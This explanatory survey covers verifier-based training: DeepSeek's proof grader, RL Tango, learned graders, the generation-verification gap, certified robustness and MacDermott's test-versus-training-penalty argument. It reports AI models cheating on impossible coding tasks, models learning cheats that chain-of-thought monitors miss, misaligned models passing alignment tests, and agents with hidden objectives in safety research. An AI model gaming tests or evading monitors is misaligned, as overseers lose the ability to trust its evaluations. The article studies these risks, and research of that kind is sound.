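This process relies on repetition and on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Suppose the grader detects a particular error in only one reading out of ten. If the readings are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 will catch the error. Training on the resulting label then teaches the grader to detect such errors in a single reading. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

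The writer and the grader also build on each other's training. In each round, the team trains the grader first, then starts the writer from the grader's weights. From the second round on, the grader starts from a model that combines both skills. The final system is a single network that both writes and checks proofs.

For the hardest contest problems, this network began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reviews of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 reviews. Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs. The network fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with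 90 for the best human contestant.

DeepSeek's comparison with rival models is weaker evidence. On 91 in-house problems, its model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category when each had to produce a proof in one attempt. But DeepSeek's own grader marked these proofs, and only DeepSeek's model had trained against versions of that grader.

### Alternating updates and a frozen verifier

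Shao and colleagues do not compare their method with one that keeps the grader fixed, so their results cannot show how much joint training contributed. *RL Tango* (2025), from researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, makes that comparison on a smaller scale.

In Tango, the generator is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model. The verifier starts as the general model Qwen2.5-7B, which is worse at mathematics. The verifier labels each step of a solution correct or incorrect, then judges the whole solution. The generator receives a reward for matching the known final answer, plus a smaller reward for steps that the verifier marks correct. No human labels the steps. The verifier receives its own reward when its overall judgement agrees with the answer key, and it gets one update for every three updates of the generator.

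Early in training, most of the generator's solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to label every solution wrong. The researchers prevented this by giving the rarer correct solutions more weight in the verifier's training. They also reduced the weight of the step rewards over time to limit the generator's opportunities to exploit them.

Tango averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for the same starting model trained with the same GRPO algorithm on final answers alone. On the AIME 2025 competition, the score rose from 10% to 20%, though with only 30 problems that is a change from three correct answers to six. The average on four benchmarks outside mathematics rose from 57.6% to 61.1%. The verifier also improved, and on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the faulty step in a solution, it outperformed the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct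 on the two hardest sets of problems, although not on average.

The researchers then froze one model at a time, using 1.5-billion-parameter models and a toy task in which the model joins the last letters of a list of words, so that a program could label every step. When they froze the generator, the verifier soon stopped improving because it saw no new kinds of solution. When they froze the verifier, which was a poor one, the generator made no progress for the first 20 training steps and ended up less accurate than a generator trained without a verifier. The same verifier became useful when they trained it alongside the generator.

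### Graders trained for a particular policy

Tango needs a stored answer for every problem and a reliable way to compare answers with it. This comparison is difficult in advanced mathematics because the same matrix or equation can be written in many equivalent forms. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 cases in which a widely used rule-based checker, math-verify, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 about whether two answers were equivalent. Human labels matched o3's judgement in 94% of them. The sample leaves out every case on which the two checkers agreed, so it doesn't give an overall error rate, but the result favours the language model as a grader of complicated answers.

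*RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta, used a language model to supply the whole reward. They collected answers to hard-to-verify problems from their policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, label each answer right or wrong. They trained Qwen3-32B on 18,774 of these examples to reason about an answer and predict its label, then used this grader's scores to train the policy.

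The policy averaged 43.4% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on hard-to-verify problems without reference answers. Training with a standard reward model, which gives a score without written reasoning, led to 36.0%. When reference answers were available, the learned grader led to 43.2% and math-verify to 35.7%.

The learned grader also changed which problems were worth training on. With math-verify, the policy did better after training on easy-to-verify problems (39.6%) than on hard-to-verify ones. With the learned grader, it did better after training on the hard-to-verify problems, while the easy ones led to only 40.9%. Improving the check made hard-to-verify problems useful for training, as the claim of shared limits would predict.

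Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a summary of the same work, gives two conditions for the method to succeed, one of which is that the grader must be stronger than the policy. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter grader for a policy of the same size brought no improvement over prompting the untrained model to grade. The same training made the 32-billion-parameter grader 10 percentage points more accurate.

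The grader also has to be trained on the policy's own answers. The researchers trained two more versions of the 32-billion-parameter grader, one on answers from a weaker Llama model and one on answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Each became more accurate on new answers from the model whose answers it was trained on, but neither improved the 1.7-billion-parameter policy. So a better score on a benchmark for graders does not guarantee a better reward. The researchers trained even the successful grader only on answers from the policy at the start of training, and did not update it as the policy changed.

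The four projects seem to disagree about how strong a verifier should be.

| Project | Verifier compared with policy | Source of the verifier's labels | When the verifier trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Usually much smaller | Answer key | At the start of each round |
| Shao and colleagues | Same network by the end | Mathematicians, then repeated checking | At the start of each round |
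| *RL Tango* | Same size, initially worse at mathematics | Answer key | Once per three generator updates |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | About 19 times larger | A larger model | Once, before the policy |

In each case, training draws on information that the policy lacks, which comes from an answer key, mathematicians, a larger model or many more readings of each proof. A small verifier can be useful if it learns from an answer key, but a policy that relies entirely on a learned grader needs one that has more information than the policy does.

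### The gap between generating and verifying

The *generation-verification gap* measures how much a verifier can improve a model's answers by selecting among them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator *f* and a verifier *g* as

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = Q(f_g) - Q(f)$$

where *Q*(*f*) is the average quality of the generator's answers and *Q*(*f*_*g*) is their average quality after the verifier has discarded or down-weighted those it scores poorly. Training tries to make the model produce the selected answers on its first attempt. If it reproduces them almost perfectly, the model improves by almost the full gap.

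For a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer, the gap depends on the same error rates that govern noisy tests in coding. Let *p* be the share of correct answers to a problem, ρ⁺ the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and *J* one minus both of its error rates. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{J\,p(1-p)}{\rho^+ + Jp}$$

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 67% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 27 percentage points between the accepted answers and all the model's answers. If the model improves until 90% of its answers are correct, 96% of the answers accepted by the same verifier are correct, and the gap shrinks to 6 points.

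The gap can therefore close either because the model has little left to learn or because its remaining mistakes have become too subtle for the verifier. If the verifier accepts 90% of wrong answers as well as 90% of correct ones, *J* is zero, and selecting the answers it accepts does not improve their quality. A developer cannot tell which has happened from the pass rate alone, since the verifier accepts about 90% of answers in both cases.

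Song and colleagues measured the gap on two sets of mathematics problems by having models grade 128 of their own answers to each problem. With almost every grading method, the smallest models had no positive gap, although they could solve some of the problems. When one model graded another's answers, the gap grew with the verifier's strength and shrank with the generator's. When a model trained repeatedly on its own selected answers, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, regardless of the model's capacity, and its answers became less varied.

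A model's own answers can serve as the verifier, without a separate model or judgement. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a majority vote among these answers and finds a positive gap on three test datasets. Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one, but if a wrong answer is more common, training on the vote will make it even more common.

DeepSeek tries to keep its verifier ahead of its prover by spending more computation on checking as the prover improves. That helps with errors the verifier sometimes detects. If it never detects a certain kind of error, checking a proof 64 times is no better than checking it once. The prover is more likely to miss the same errors when it starts from the verifier's weights. Kirchner and colleagues likewise found that a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the training rounds, and they suspect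 that a prover similar to the verifier can more easily anticipate its mistakes.

The mathematicians' marks suggest that blind spots had not seriously harmed DeepSeek's system at olympiad level. The proofs they judged fully correct had passed all 64 checks, and when the system failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its attempts. Their marking served as a held-out check, which requires someone who is able to judge the proofs.

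### Judgements without a reliable grader

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine what happens when nobody can supply such marks. They consider a plan to have AI agents take over more and more of AI safety research. At each stage, agents and humans would estimate the probability that the next, more capable agent is not pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents tried to sabotage the research.

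The difficulty is with what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Some tasks without clear criteria are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. It is much harder to decide what a model's score on an honesty test implies about its behaviour in use.

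Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the studies share a false assumption that makes all of them miss it, that chance rises to about 5%. DeepSeek's 64 readings of a proof could also share an error, but in that case a mathematician can determine whether the proof is correct.

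Training on human approval makes these errors harder to find because the agent learns to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice, leaving mostly ones they miss. Human researchers also make undetected errors, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, and in most sciences later experiments eventually expose them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. But a wrong safety assessment could be discovered only after the developer has released a dangerous system.

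The evidence that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones is so far indirect. The paper cites false proofs that look convincing and a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. It also says that many such errors are relatively easy to catch now, so the argument depends on expecting them to become harder to catch as the work becomes harder to check.

One remedy resembles Ansh's proposal to train on problems that humans can still judge. For example, a developer could reward an agent for predicting the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing new experiments on honesty. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn to predict a bad measure. The developer also has to find out whether the skill has carried over. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to do this, either with a theory good enough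 to predict when skills will carry over or with a better check on the real task.

Scalable oversight aims to supply that better check, usually by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. DeepSeek's meta-verifier does this by checking whether a reported flaw is real instead of whether the proof is correct. In mathematics the smaller answers are easy to combine, because one confirmed fatal flaw invalidates a proof. A safety assessment must weigh many uncertain and correlated findings, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods such as debate between AI systems do not handle this well. Some of the smaller questions would also still be hard to judge. Splitting the task helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and the paper leaves open how often that is true in alignment research.

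Bowkis and colleagues, like Ansh, propose testing such remedies on problems where someone knows the answer. Non-experts could supervise work that a specialist can judge, or agents could tackle research questions that scientists answered after the agents' training cutoff.

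## Neural networks trained so that their robustness can be proved

Bowkis and colleagues worry about judgements that nobody can confirm, but a computer can prove some narrow facts about a neural network, much as Lean's checker confirms a formal proof in mathematics. The most studied of these facts is that small changes to an image will not change a classifier's answer. Developers can build part of the proof into training, and the network cannot learn to pass the check unless the fact is true. But the methods that work best for checking a finished network are often worse than others for training one, which counts against treating checking and training as a single problem.

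### Proving that an answer will not change

An image classifier gives each possible label a score and answers with the highest-scoring label. Changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice can make the classifier choose a wrong label. Researchers call such altered images *adversarial examples* and write programs, called attacks, to search for them. When an attack finds nothing, the network may be robust, or the search may have been too weak. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), recall a defence that seemed to prevent adversarial examples until other researchers broke it. They wanted a guarantee against every attack, including ones not yet invented.

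*Formal verification* replaces the search with a proof. The verifier takes an image and a radius ε, and tries to prove that the *margin* stays above zero for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. There are too many such images to test one by one, so the verifier works with ranges of numbers.

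The simplest method, *interval bound propagation* (IBP), calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take, one layer at a time. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights *W* and adds constants *b*, and the inputs lie within *r* of *c*, then the outputs lie within *r*′ of *c*′, where

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

and |*W*| means the weights with their minus signs removed. Most layers then apply a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. IBP applies it to both ends of each range.

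Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, each of which may move by up to 0.1:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad \text{margin} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.7$$

Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ do too. Adding their lowest values and subtracting 1.7 gives a lower bound of −0.1, and the highest values give an upper bound of 0.7. The interval check fails because this range includes negative numbers.

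Yet the network is robust. *h*₁ reaches 0.8 only when *x*₂ is 0.1, and *h*₂ reaches it only when *x*₂ is −0.1, so they can't both be 0.8 for the same input. Both stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, *x*₂ cancels out and the margin is 2*x*₁ − 1.7. Its true range is 0.1 to 0.5. A verifier that keeps the formula for each unit, and not only its range, finds this range exactly. Researchers call a bound *tighter* the closer it is to the true range.

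The interval check is *sound*, because it never passes a network whose answer could change, but it is not *complete*, because it fails to pass some robust networks. Complete verifiers usually rely on *branch and bound*. When the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative, the verifier splits the problem into two cases and bounds each one separately. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Twenty such ReLUs could require about a million cases. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers therefore set a time limit, so even a complete verifier leaves some images undecided.

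### Putting the bound into training

Developers can use attacks to train a network as well as to test it. In *adversarial training*, they attack the network at every step and train it to classify the altered images correctly. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove that they do.

*Certified training* uses the bound instead. Training reduces a number called the *loss*, and for two labels a common choice is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the margin grows. The tiny network has a margin of 0.3 on the original input, so ordinary training would use a loss of 0.554. A perfect attack would find the true lowest margin, 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.644. Certified training puts the interval bound of −0.1 into the formula and gets 0.744. This figure is never lower than the true worst-case loss. If training brings the certified loss below 0.693, the bound is above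 zero and the network is provably robust on this input.

A small change to the example shows how training does this. Suppose *x*₂ is multiplied by a weight *w* in both units, so that the original network has *w* = 1. The true lowest margin is still 0.1 for any *w* between 0 and 1, because *x*₂ still cancels out, but the interval bound is 0.1 − 0.2*w*. Training on the bound therefore reduces *w*, and the check passes once *w* falls below 0.5. The network was already robust near this input, and training only made its robustness easy to prove.

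Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues found the same effect in real networks in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). Interval bounds can be very weak for a network that wasn't trained with them. But with a suitable loss, and settings that change gradually during training, the network adapts until the bounds are tight. This crude method trained faster and more stably than more sophisticated ones, and its networks had the best verified accuracy at the time on three standard image datasets.

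### What training cannot fake, and what it costs

Interval bounds provably contain every possible output, whatever the network's weights. Training changes only the weights, so if the verifier's code is correct, no amount of optimisation against the check can produce a network that passes on an image without being robust there. Unlike a coding test with gaps, the check can err only by rejecting networks that are robust, and training on it reduces those errors.

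This kind of training reduces ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. In the tiny network, reducing *w* to 0.4 lets the check pass, but it also weakens the network's response to *x*₂ everywhere else. On the input *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 2, the original network has a margin of 0.3 and the new one has a margin of −0.9. If the original network classified this input correctly, the new one misclassifies it. Real training adjusts every weight at once and may recover some of the lost accuracy, but it is limited to networks for which the bounds work well.

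Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare an adversarially trained network with a certified one that has the same structure. Both classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The radius is 2/255, which means each pixel value can change by at most two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The adversarially trained network labels 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and withstands a strong attack on 72.41%, but a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness for any of the first ten. The certified network labels 79.21% correctly and withstands the attack on 68.39%, and the verifier proves robustness for 65.08%.

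The certified network is therefore robust on between 65.08% and 68.39% of images. The adversarially trained network could be robust on anywhere from near zero to 72.41%, so it may well be the more robust of the two. With the certified network, the developer has given up 9.5 points of ordinary accuracy, and the clearest gain is knowing how robust the network is.

The percentage of images proved robust can mislead even when the proof for each image is sound. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings by looking at test-set results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on a separate validation set, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. Tuning on the test set had inflated that percentage.

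### Tighter bounds that train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether training on tighter bounds than interval bounds gives better results, using five kinds of bound. They first measured the tightness of each bound on an ordinary network trained to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They raised the radius in small steps, recorded the share of images that each bound could certify, and used the area under the resulting curve as the measure of tightness. They then trained networks of the same design on each bound and verified them with the same bound, at a radius of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

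| Bound | Tightness on the ordinary network | Jumps as weights change | High sensitivity to weights | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | No | No | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | Yes | No | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | Yes | Yes | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | No | Yes | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | Yes | Yes | 70.2% |

CROWN was the best bound for checking the ordinary network, but training on it produced a network with 16.6 points less certified accuracy than training on IBP, the worst bound for checking. Training on DeepZ, which is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound, did no better.

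Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one bound is always tighter than another, the best possible network for the tighter bound has at least as much certified accuracy. This is because the tighter bound certifies at least as many images on the looser bound's best network, and its own best network can only match or improve on that number. hBox is always tighter than IBP, yet training with hBox led to fewer certified images. So training must have failed to find the better networks that exist.

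Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the bounds. The first is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, the local slope of the loss, which does not show that a jump is near. They illustrate this with a single unit that outputs ReLU(*x* + *w*) + 1 for *x* between −1 and 1. For any *w* up to 1, the unit's true lowest output is 1. CROWN's lower bound is also exactly 1 when *w* is zero or slightly below. When *w* rises just above zero, CROWN switches to a different approximation of the ReLU and its bound drops to almost 0.

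The other property is sensitivity, which is how a bound changes as training shifts the network's weights. When the weights in the first layer shift, an interval bound changes along straight lines, while a CROWN or DeepZ bound changes as a ratio of polynomials. In a network with two hidden layers and 100 units in every layer, the upper limit on the degree of those polynomials is 60,000. Curves of high degree can have many dips in which training gets stuck.

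A further experiment supports the explanation about jumps more directly than the comparison of five bounds does, because those bounds differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened the interval bounds by amounts that jumped as the weights changed, and varied the number of jumps while keeping the looseness about the same. At one level of looseness, certified accuracy was 78.3% with the fewest jumps and 11.3% with the most, which is roughly what a network would score by naming the same digit every time. When they loosened the bounds only slightly, the number of jumps made little difference.

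The paradox has exceptions. It rarely appears at small radii. At a radius of 0.1 on the same digits, training with DeepZ gave 94.9% certified accuracy and training with IBP gave 94.6%. On a different network trained on pictures of clothing, CROWN-IBP (R) slightly outperformed IBP. Most of the figures come from a single training run. But when the team repeated the IBP run with ten random starting points, the results varied by about half a point, far less than IBP's lead over CROWN and DeepZ at the larger radius.

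Better optimisation can reverse the result. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues replaced the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random changes to them. This rounds off the jumps and makes the dips shallower. In one comparison, it raised certified accuracy from 90.04% to 91.88% for networks trained on DeepPoly, a bound mathematically identical to CROWN, and lowered it from 91.23% to 90.46% for those trained on IBP. Too little averaging leaves the dips in place, while too much flattens the loss until it no longer guides training.

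A bound can therefore be good for checking and bad for training. Checking requires only an accurate number for a fixed network, while training also depends on how that number changes with the weights. The work on smoothing suggests that researchers can bring checking and training closer together, but by improving the training method without changing the check.

Which bound certifies the most images depends on how the network was trained. On the digit network trained with IBP, IBP certified 86.8% of images, while CROWN and DeepZ each certified at most 47%. On the networks trained with CROWN or DeepZ, IBP certified almost none. CROWN and DeepZ give tighter bounds than IBP on ordinary networks, but a network can adapt so closely to one method of proof that a usually stronger method certifies far fewer images.

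### Training with one bound and verifying with another

After training, the developer can use a slower check. Jovanović and colleagues say that finished networks are best certified with verifiers that are too slow to use during training. De Palma allows branch and bound up to 600 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass at that rate could take 347 days, and certified training often needs hundreds of passes.

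Leading methods therefore train on a cheap loss and leave the proof until afterwards. One common loss mixes the result of an attack with the interval bound:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

The attack may miss the worst altered image, so the first term can be too low, while the second is usually too high. The number α sets the balance between them. The mixture can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it is no longer a sound check. Balauca and colleagues point out that the leading methods give up soundness on purpose, because strict interval bounds restrict the network too much. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier still has to prove robustness for each image after training.

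AD-CERT, proposed by Melis and colleagues, changes the first term. It alters an image to fool the network being trained, then trains the network to give the altered image the same label probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the original. The researchers tried values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. As α fell, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply. A small weight on the bound was therefore enough to keep the network provable, and a larger one reduced accuracy without adding proofs.

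The table compares AD-CERT with training on interval bounds (IBP), using figures that Melis and colleagues collected. The IBP results are better than those from 2018 because they come from later networks with carefully tuned settings.

| Images and radius | IBP: ordinary accuracy | IBP: certified | AD-CERT: ordinary accuracy | AD-CERT: certified | Teacher: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
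| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.85% | 93.98% | 99.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 79.21% | 65.08% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 73.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 40.06% | 28.19% | 46.78% |

On photographs at small radii, newer methods have added eight or nine points of certified accuracy and raised ordinary accuracy even more. At the larger radius on CIFAR-10, they have added about half a point of certified accuracy. The SortNet network does better there, with 40.39% certified accuracy, because its design limits how fast its outputs can change as its inputs change. Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled for methods based on IBP.

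Some of the reported progress reflects how much effort researchers put into tuning each method. *CTBENCH* (2024), a shared library for comparing these methods, found that the advantage of recent ones shrinks considerably once older ones have equally good settings. Kaulen and colleagues searched the settings more thoroughly and raised an existing method's ordinary and certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by about two points each, though they chose the settings on the test set. They also object to ranking methods by a single result. A developer can usually trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, and the best method depends on which matters more. For example, De Palma's method had higher ordinary accuracy than AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius but slightly lower certified accuracy.

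Certified training gives qualified support to the claim that checking and training can share tools. It puts a component of a verifier inside the training loop, which makes the finished network much easier to verify. But training works best with a loose bound mixed with an attack, while the final proof depends on tight bounds and hours of computation. In the study by Kaulen and colleagues, verifying the networks from one training method on CIFAR-10 took 1,311 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks came out best. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, and stop using ever longer time limits to prove robustness on a few more images.

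### Limits of scale and of specification

These networks are tiny by current standards. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), which presents a new verification method, uses a digit classifier with 166,406 parameters and a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 1.05 million. The "small" coding models in Zhang's experiment had at least a thousand times as many parameters. Faster bounds can handle larger image networks, but the share of images with provable robustness still falls on harder tasks. De Palma trained on photographs from the large ImageNet collection, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. With a radius of just 1/255, the best method certified 14.12% of images. Its ordinary accuracy was 28.62%, compared with about 40% for an adversarially trained network of the same design.

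Randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added, works on larger networks. But its guarantee is only probabilistic, and it requires extra computation every time someone uses the network.

The other limit is that a proof covers only the property someone wrote down, and a larger verifier would not remove it. For these classifiers, the property is that the label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than ε. The proof does not cover a rotated photograph, a sticker on a road sign or an image outside the set that the verifier examined. It also does not establish that the label is right. A network that gives every image the same label has this property, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network also labels correctly.

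Useful properties are harder to write down for a language model than for an image classifier. A pixel radius works for images because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. With text, adding the word "not" to an instruction should change the answer, even though rewording a whole paragraph may leave the right answer the same. Honesty is harder still to express as a formula. A developer could choose a measurable proxy for it and train a model until a sound verifier proved that the proxy held, but the model might satisfy the formula in a way that the developer would not call honest.

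## One imperfect test used as a training penalty or as a final exam

Nobody has a sound test for honesty, or for *alignment* in general (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). A developer with only an imperfect test can build it into training or save it until training is over. In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that the same test can be valuable as a final exam and worthless as a training signal. If he is right, that is a strong reason not to use the same imperfect test for both purposes.

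### MacDermott's scenario

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model. An idea picked at random produces an aligned model only 10% of the time. This 10% is the *base rate*, the share of models from a given training method that have the wanted property before any check. The developer also has a test that 90% of the aligned models pass and 90% of the misaligned ones fail. But whenever a misaligned model fails, some slight change to its weights would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

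Suppose the developer uses the test only after training. She trains a model with a random idea and tests it. If it fails, she discards it and tries another idea. Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would be misaligned, and 90 of those would pass too. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned, five times the base rate of 10%. Since 18% of all models pass, she needs about 5.6 training runs on average to get one that passes.

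Now suppose she adds to the training loss a penalty for failing the test. Training makes small adjustments to the weights, and a small adjustment is enough for a failing misaligned model to pass. The 810 misaligned models and 10 aligned models that would have failed the exam now pass.

| Out of 1,000 models | Aligned | Misaligned | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test as a final exam | 90 | 90 | 50% |
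| Pass after training with the penalty | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The second row is a guess about how training behaves, and MacDermott says only that 10% is the probable result. The 50% follows from arithmetic. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passing model is aligned:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

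Odds are the number of aligned models for each misaligned one, so a base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The fraction is the test's *likelihood ratio*, here 0.9/0.1, or 9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

These pass rates describe models that the developer trained without the test. The exam only sorts such models, so the rates and the calculation still hold. The penalty produces different models, and the misaligned ones pass almost every time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which leaves the odds of alignment at about 1 to 9. Using the old ratio of 9 would lead to the wrong conclusion that half the models that passed were aligned.

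MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Both use the same test, translating the sentence "I want a million pounds" into French. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate it, and the first person who succeeds probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. The first person to read it looks up the translation and collects the money, whether or not they speak French.

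The exam is much less useful when aligned models are rarer and the test is weaker. If only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass changes the odds of alignment from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, or about 2%. A second test can help a lot. With the original base rate and two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, a model that passes both has odds of 9 to 1, so it is 90% likely to be aligned. The developer then needs about 11 runs for each success.

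That 90% depends on the tests making unrelated mistakes. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, while aligned models still fail the two tests independently, the figure drops to 64%. If every misaligned model that passes one test also passes the other, the second test is useless.

### Objections to relying on the exam

MacDermott's calculation assumes that each training idea has an independent 10% chance of working. But researchers who read each other's work tend to share assumptions, so their ideas may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea on the list works, and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first run is still 50% likely to be aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the second is 10% likely to be aligned, because the first model's failure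 was evidence that nothing on the list works. If two models fail before a third passes, the third is about 1% likely to be aligned.

A developer who keeps training models until one passes the exam will eventually get a pass whether alignment is easy or hard. Averaged over all these cases, that model is aligned 10% of the time, no better than if she had released her first attempt untested. The exam would still have been useful if she had treated the early failures as a reason to stop. MacDermott's argument therefore works best when some of the ideas succeed and others don't.

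Cost is another difficulty. If each training run costs $10 billion, getting a model that passes costs $56 billion on average. A developer who can afford only three runs has a 55% chance of getting no passing model, and if that happens, may be tempted to release one that failed.

MacDermott also concedes that real developers do not pick ideas at random. They use the scores of earlier models to choose what to try next, and they aim for the highest score they can get. This is a form of optimisation, and enough of it will fit the models to the test, as when a developer makes twenty decisions from one validation set. But he says machine learning researchers find this a much smaller problem in practice than fitting to the training data.

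Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) takes the indirect route more seriously. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes a short fable by the researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog stops training from adjusting a model's reasoning directly. Toad points out that selection pressure remains. If a monitor catches a model cheating and the developer fixes only the loopholes the monitor caught, the next model may learn the cheats that the monitor misses. OpenAI had acknowledged this risk but had found no evidence of it when Mowshowitz wrote.

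A partial remedy comes from statistics, where researchers who test many hypotheses on the same data demand stronger evidence for each, because some will look true by chance. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT stands for "chain of thought") quotes a proposal by Beren Millidge to do the same with models, giving more scrutiny to those that have gone through more rounds of correction. Developers would also keep some tests out of the correction process and abort it if any of those tests detected a problem.

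### When training on the test is the better choice

A reply to MacDermott accepts that training on a test makes it less informative, but denies that this settles which method is better. It writes Bayes' rule so that every term depends on how the developer trained the model:

$$o(A \mid T, \text{training}) = \frac{P(T \mid A, \text{training})}{P(T \mid \neg A, \text{training})} \times o(A \mid \text{training})$$

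Here *A* means that the model is aligned, ¬*A* that it is not, *T* that it passes the test, and *o* stands for odds. The last term is the base rate, expressed as odds. In MacDermott's scenario, the penalty can change the likelihood ratio, but the base rate stays at 10%. If the penalty also makes more models aligned, the developer could gain more from the higher base rate than she loses from the weaker test.

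For example, suppose training on the test raises the base rate from 10% to 40% and cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1.5. The odds before testing are then 4 to 6. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1 to 1, so a passing model is again 50% likely to be aligned. The two methods give the same result because the base-rate odds rose by a factor of six and the likelihood ratio fell by the same factor. If the base rate rose only to 20%, a passing model would be 27% likely to be aligned.

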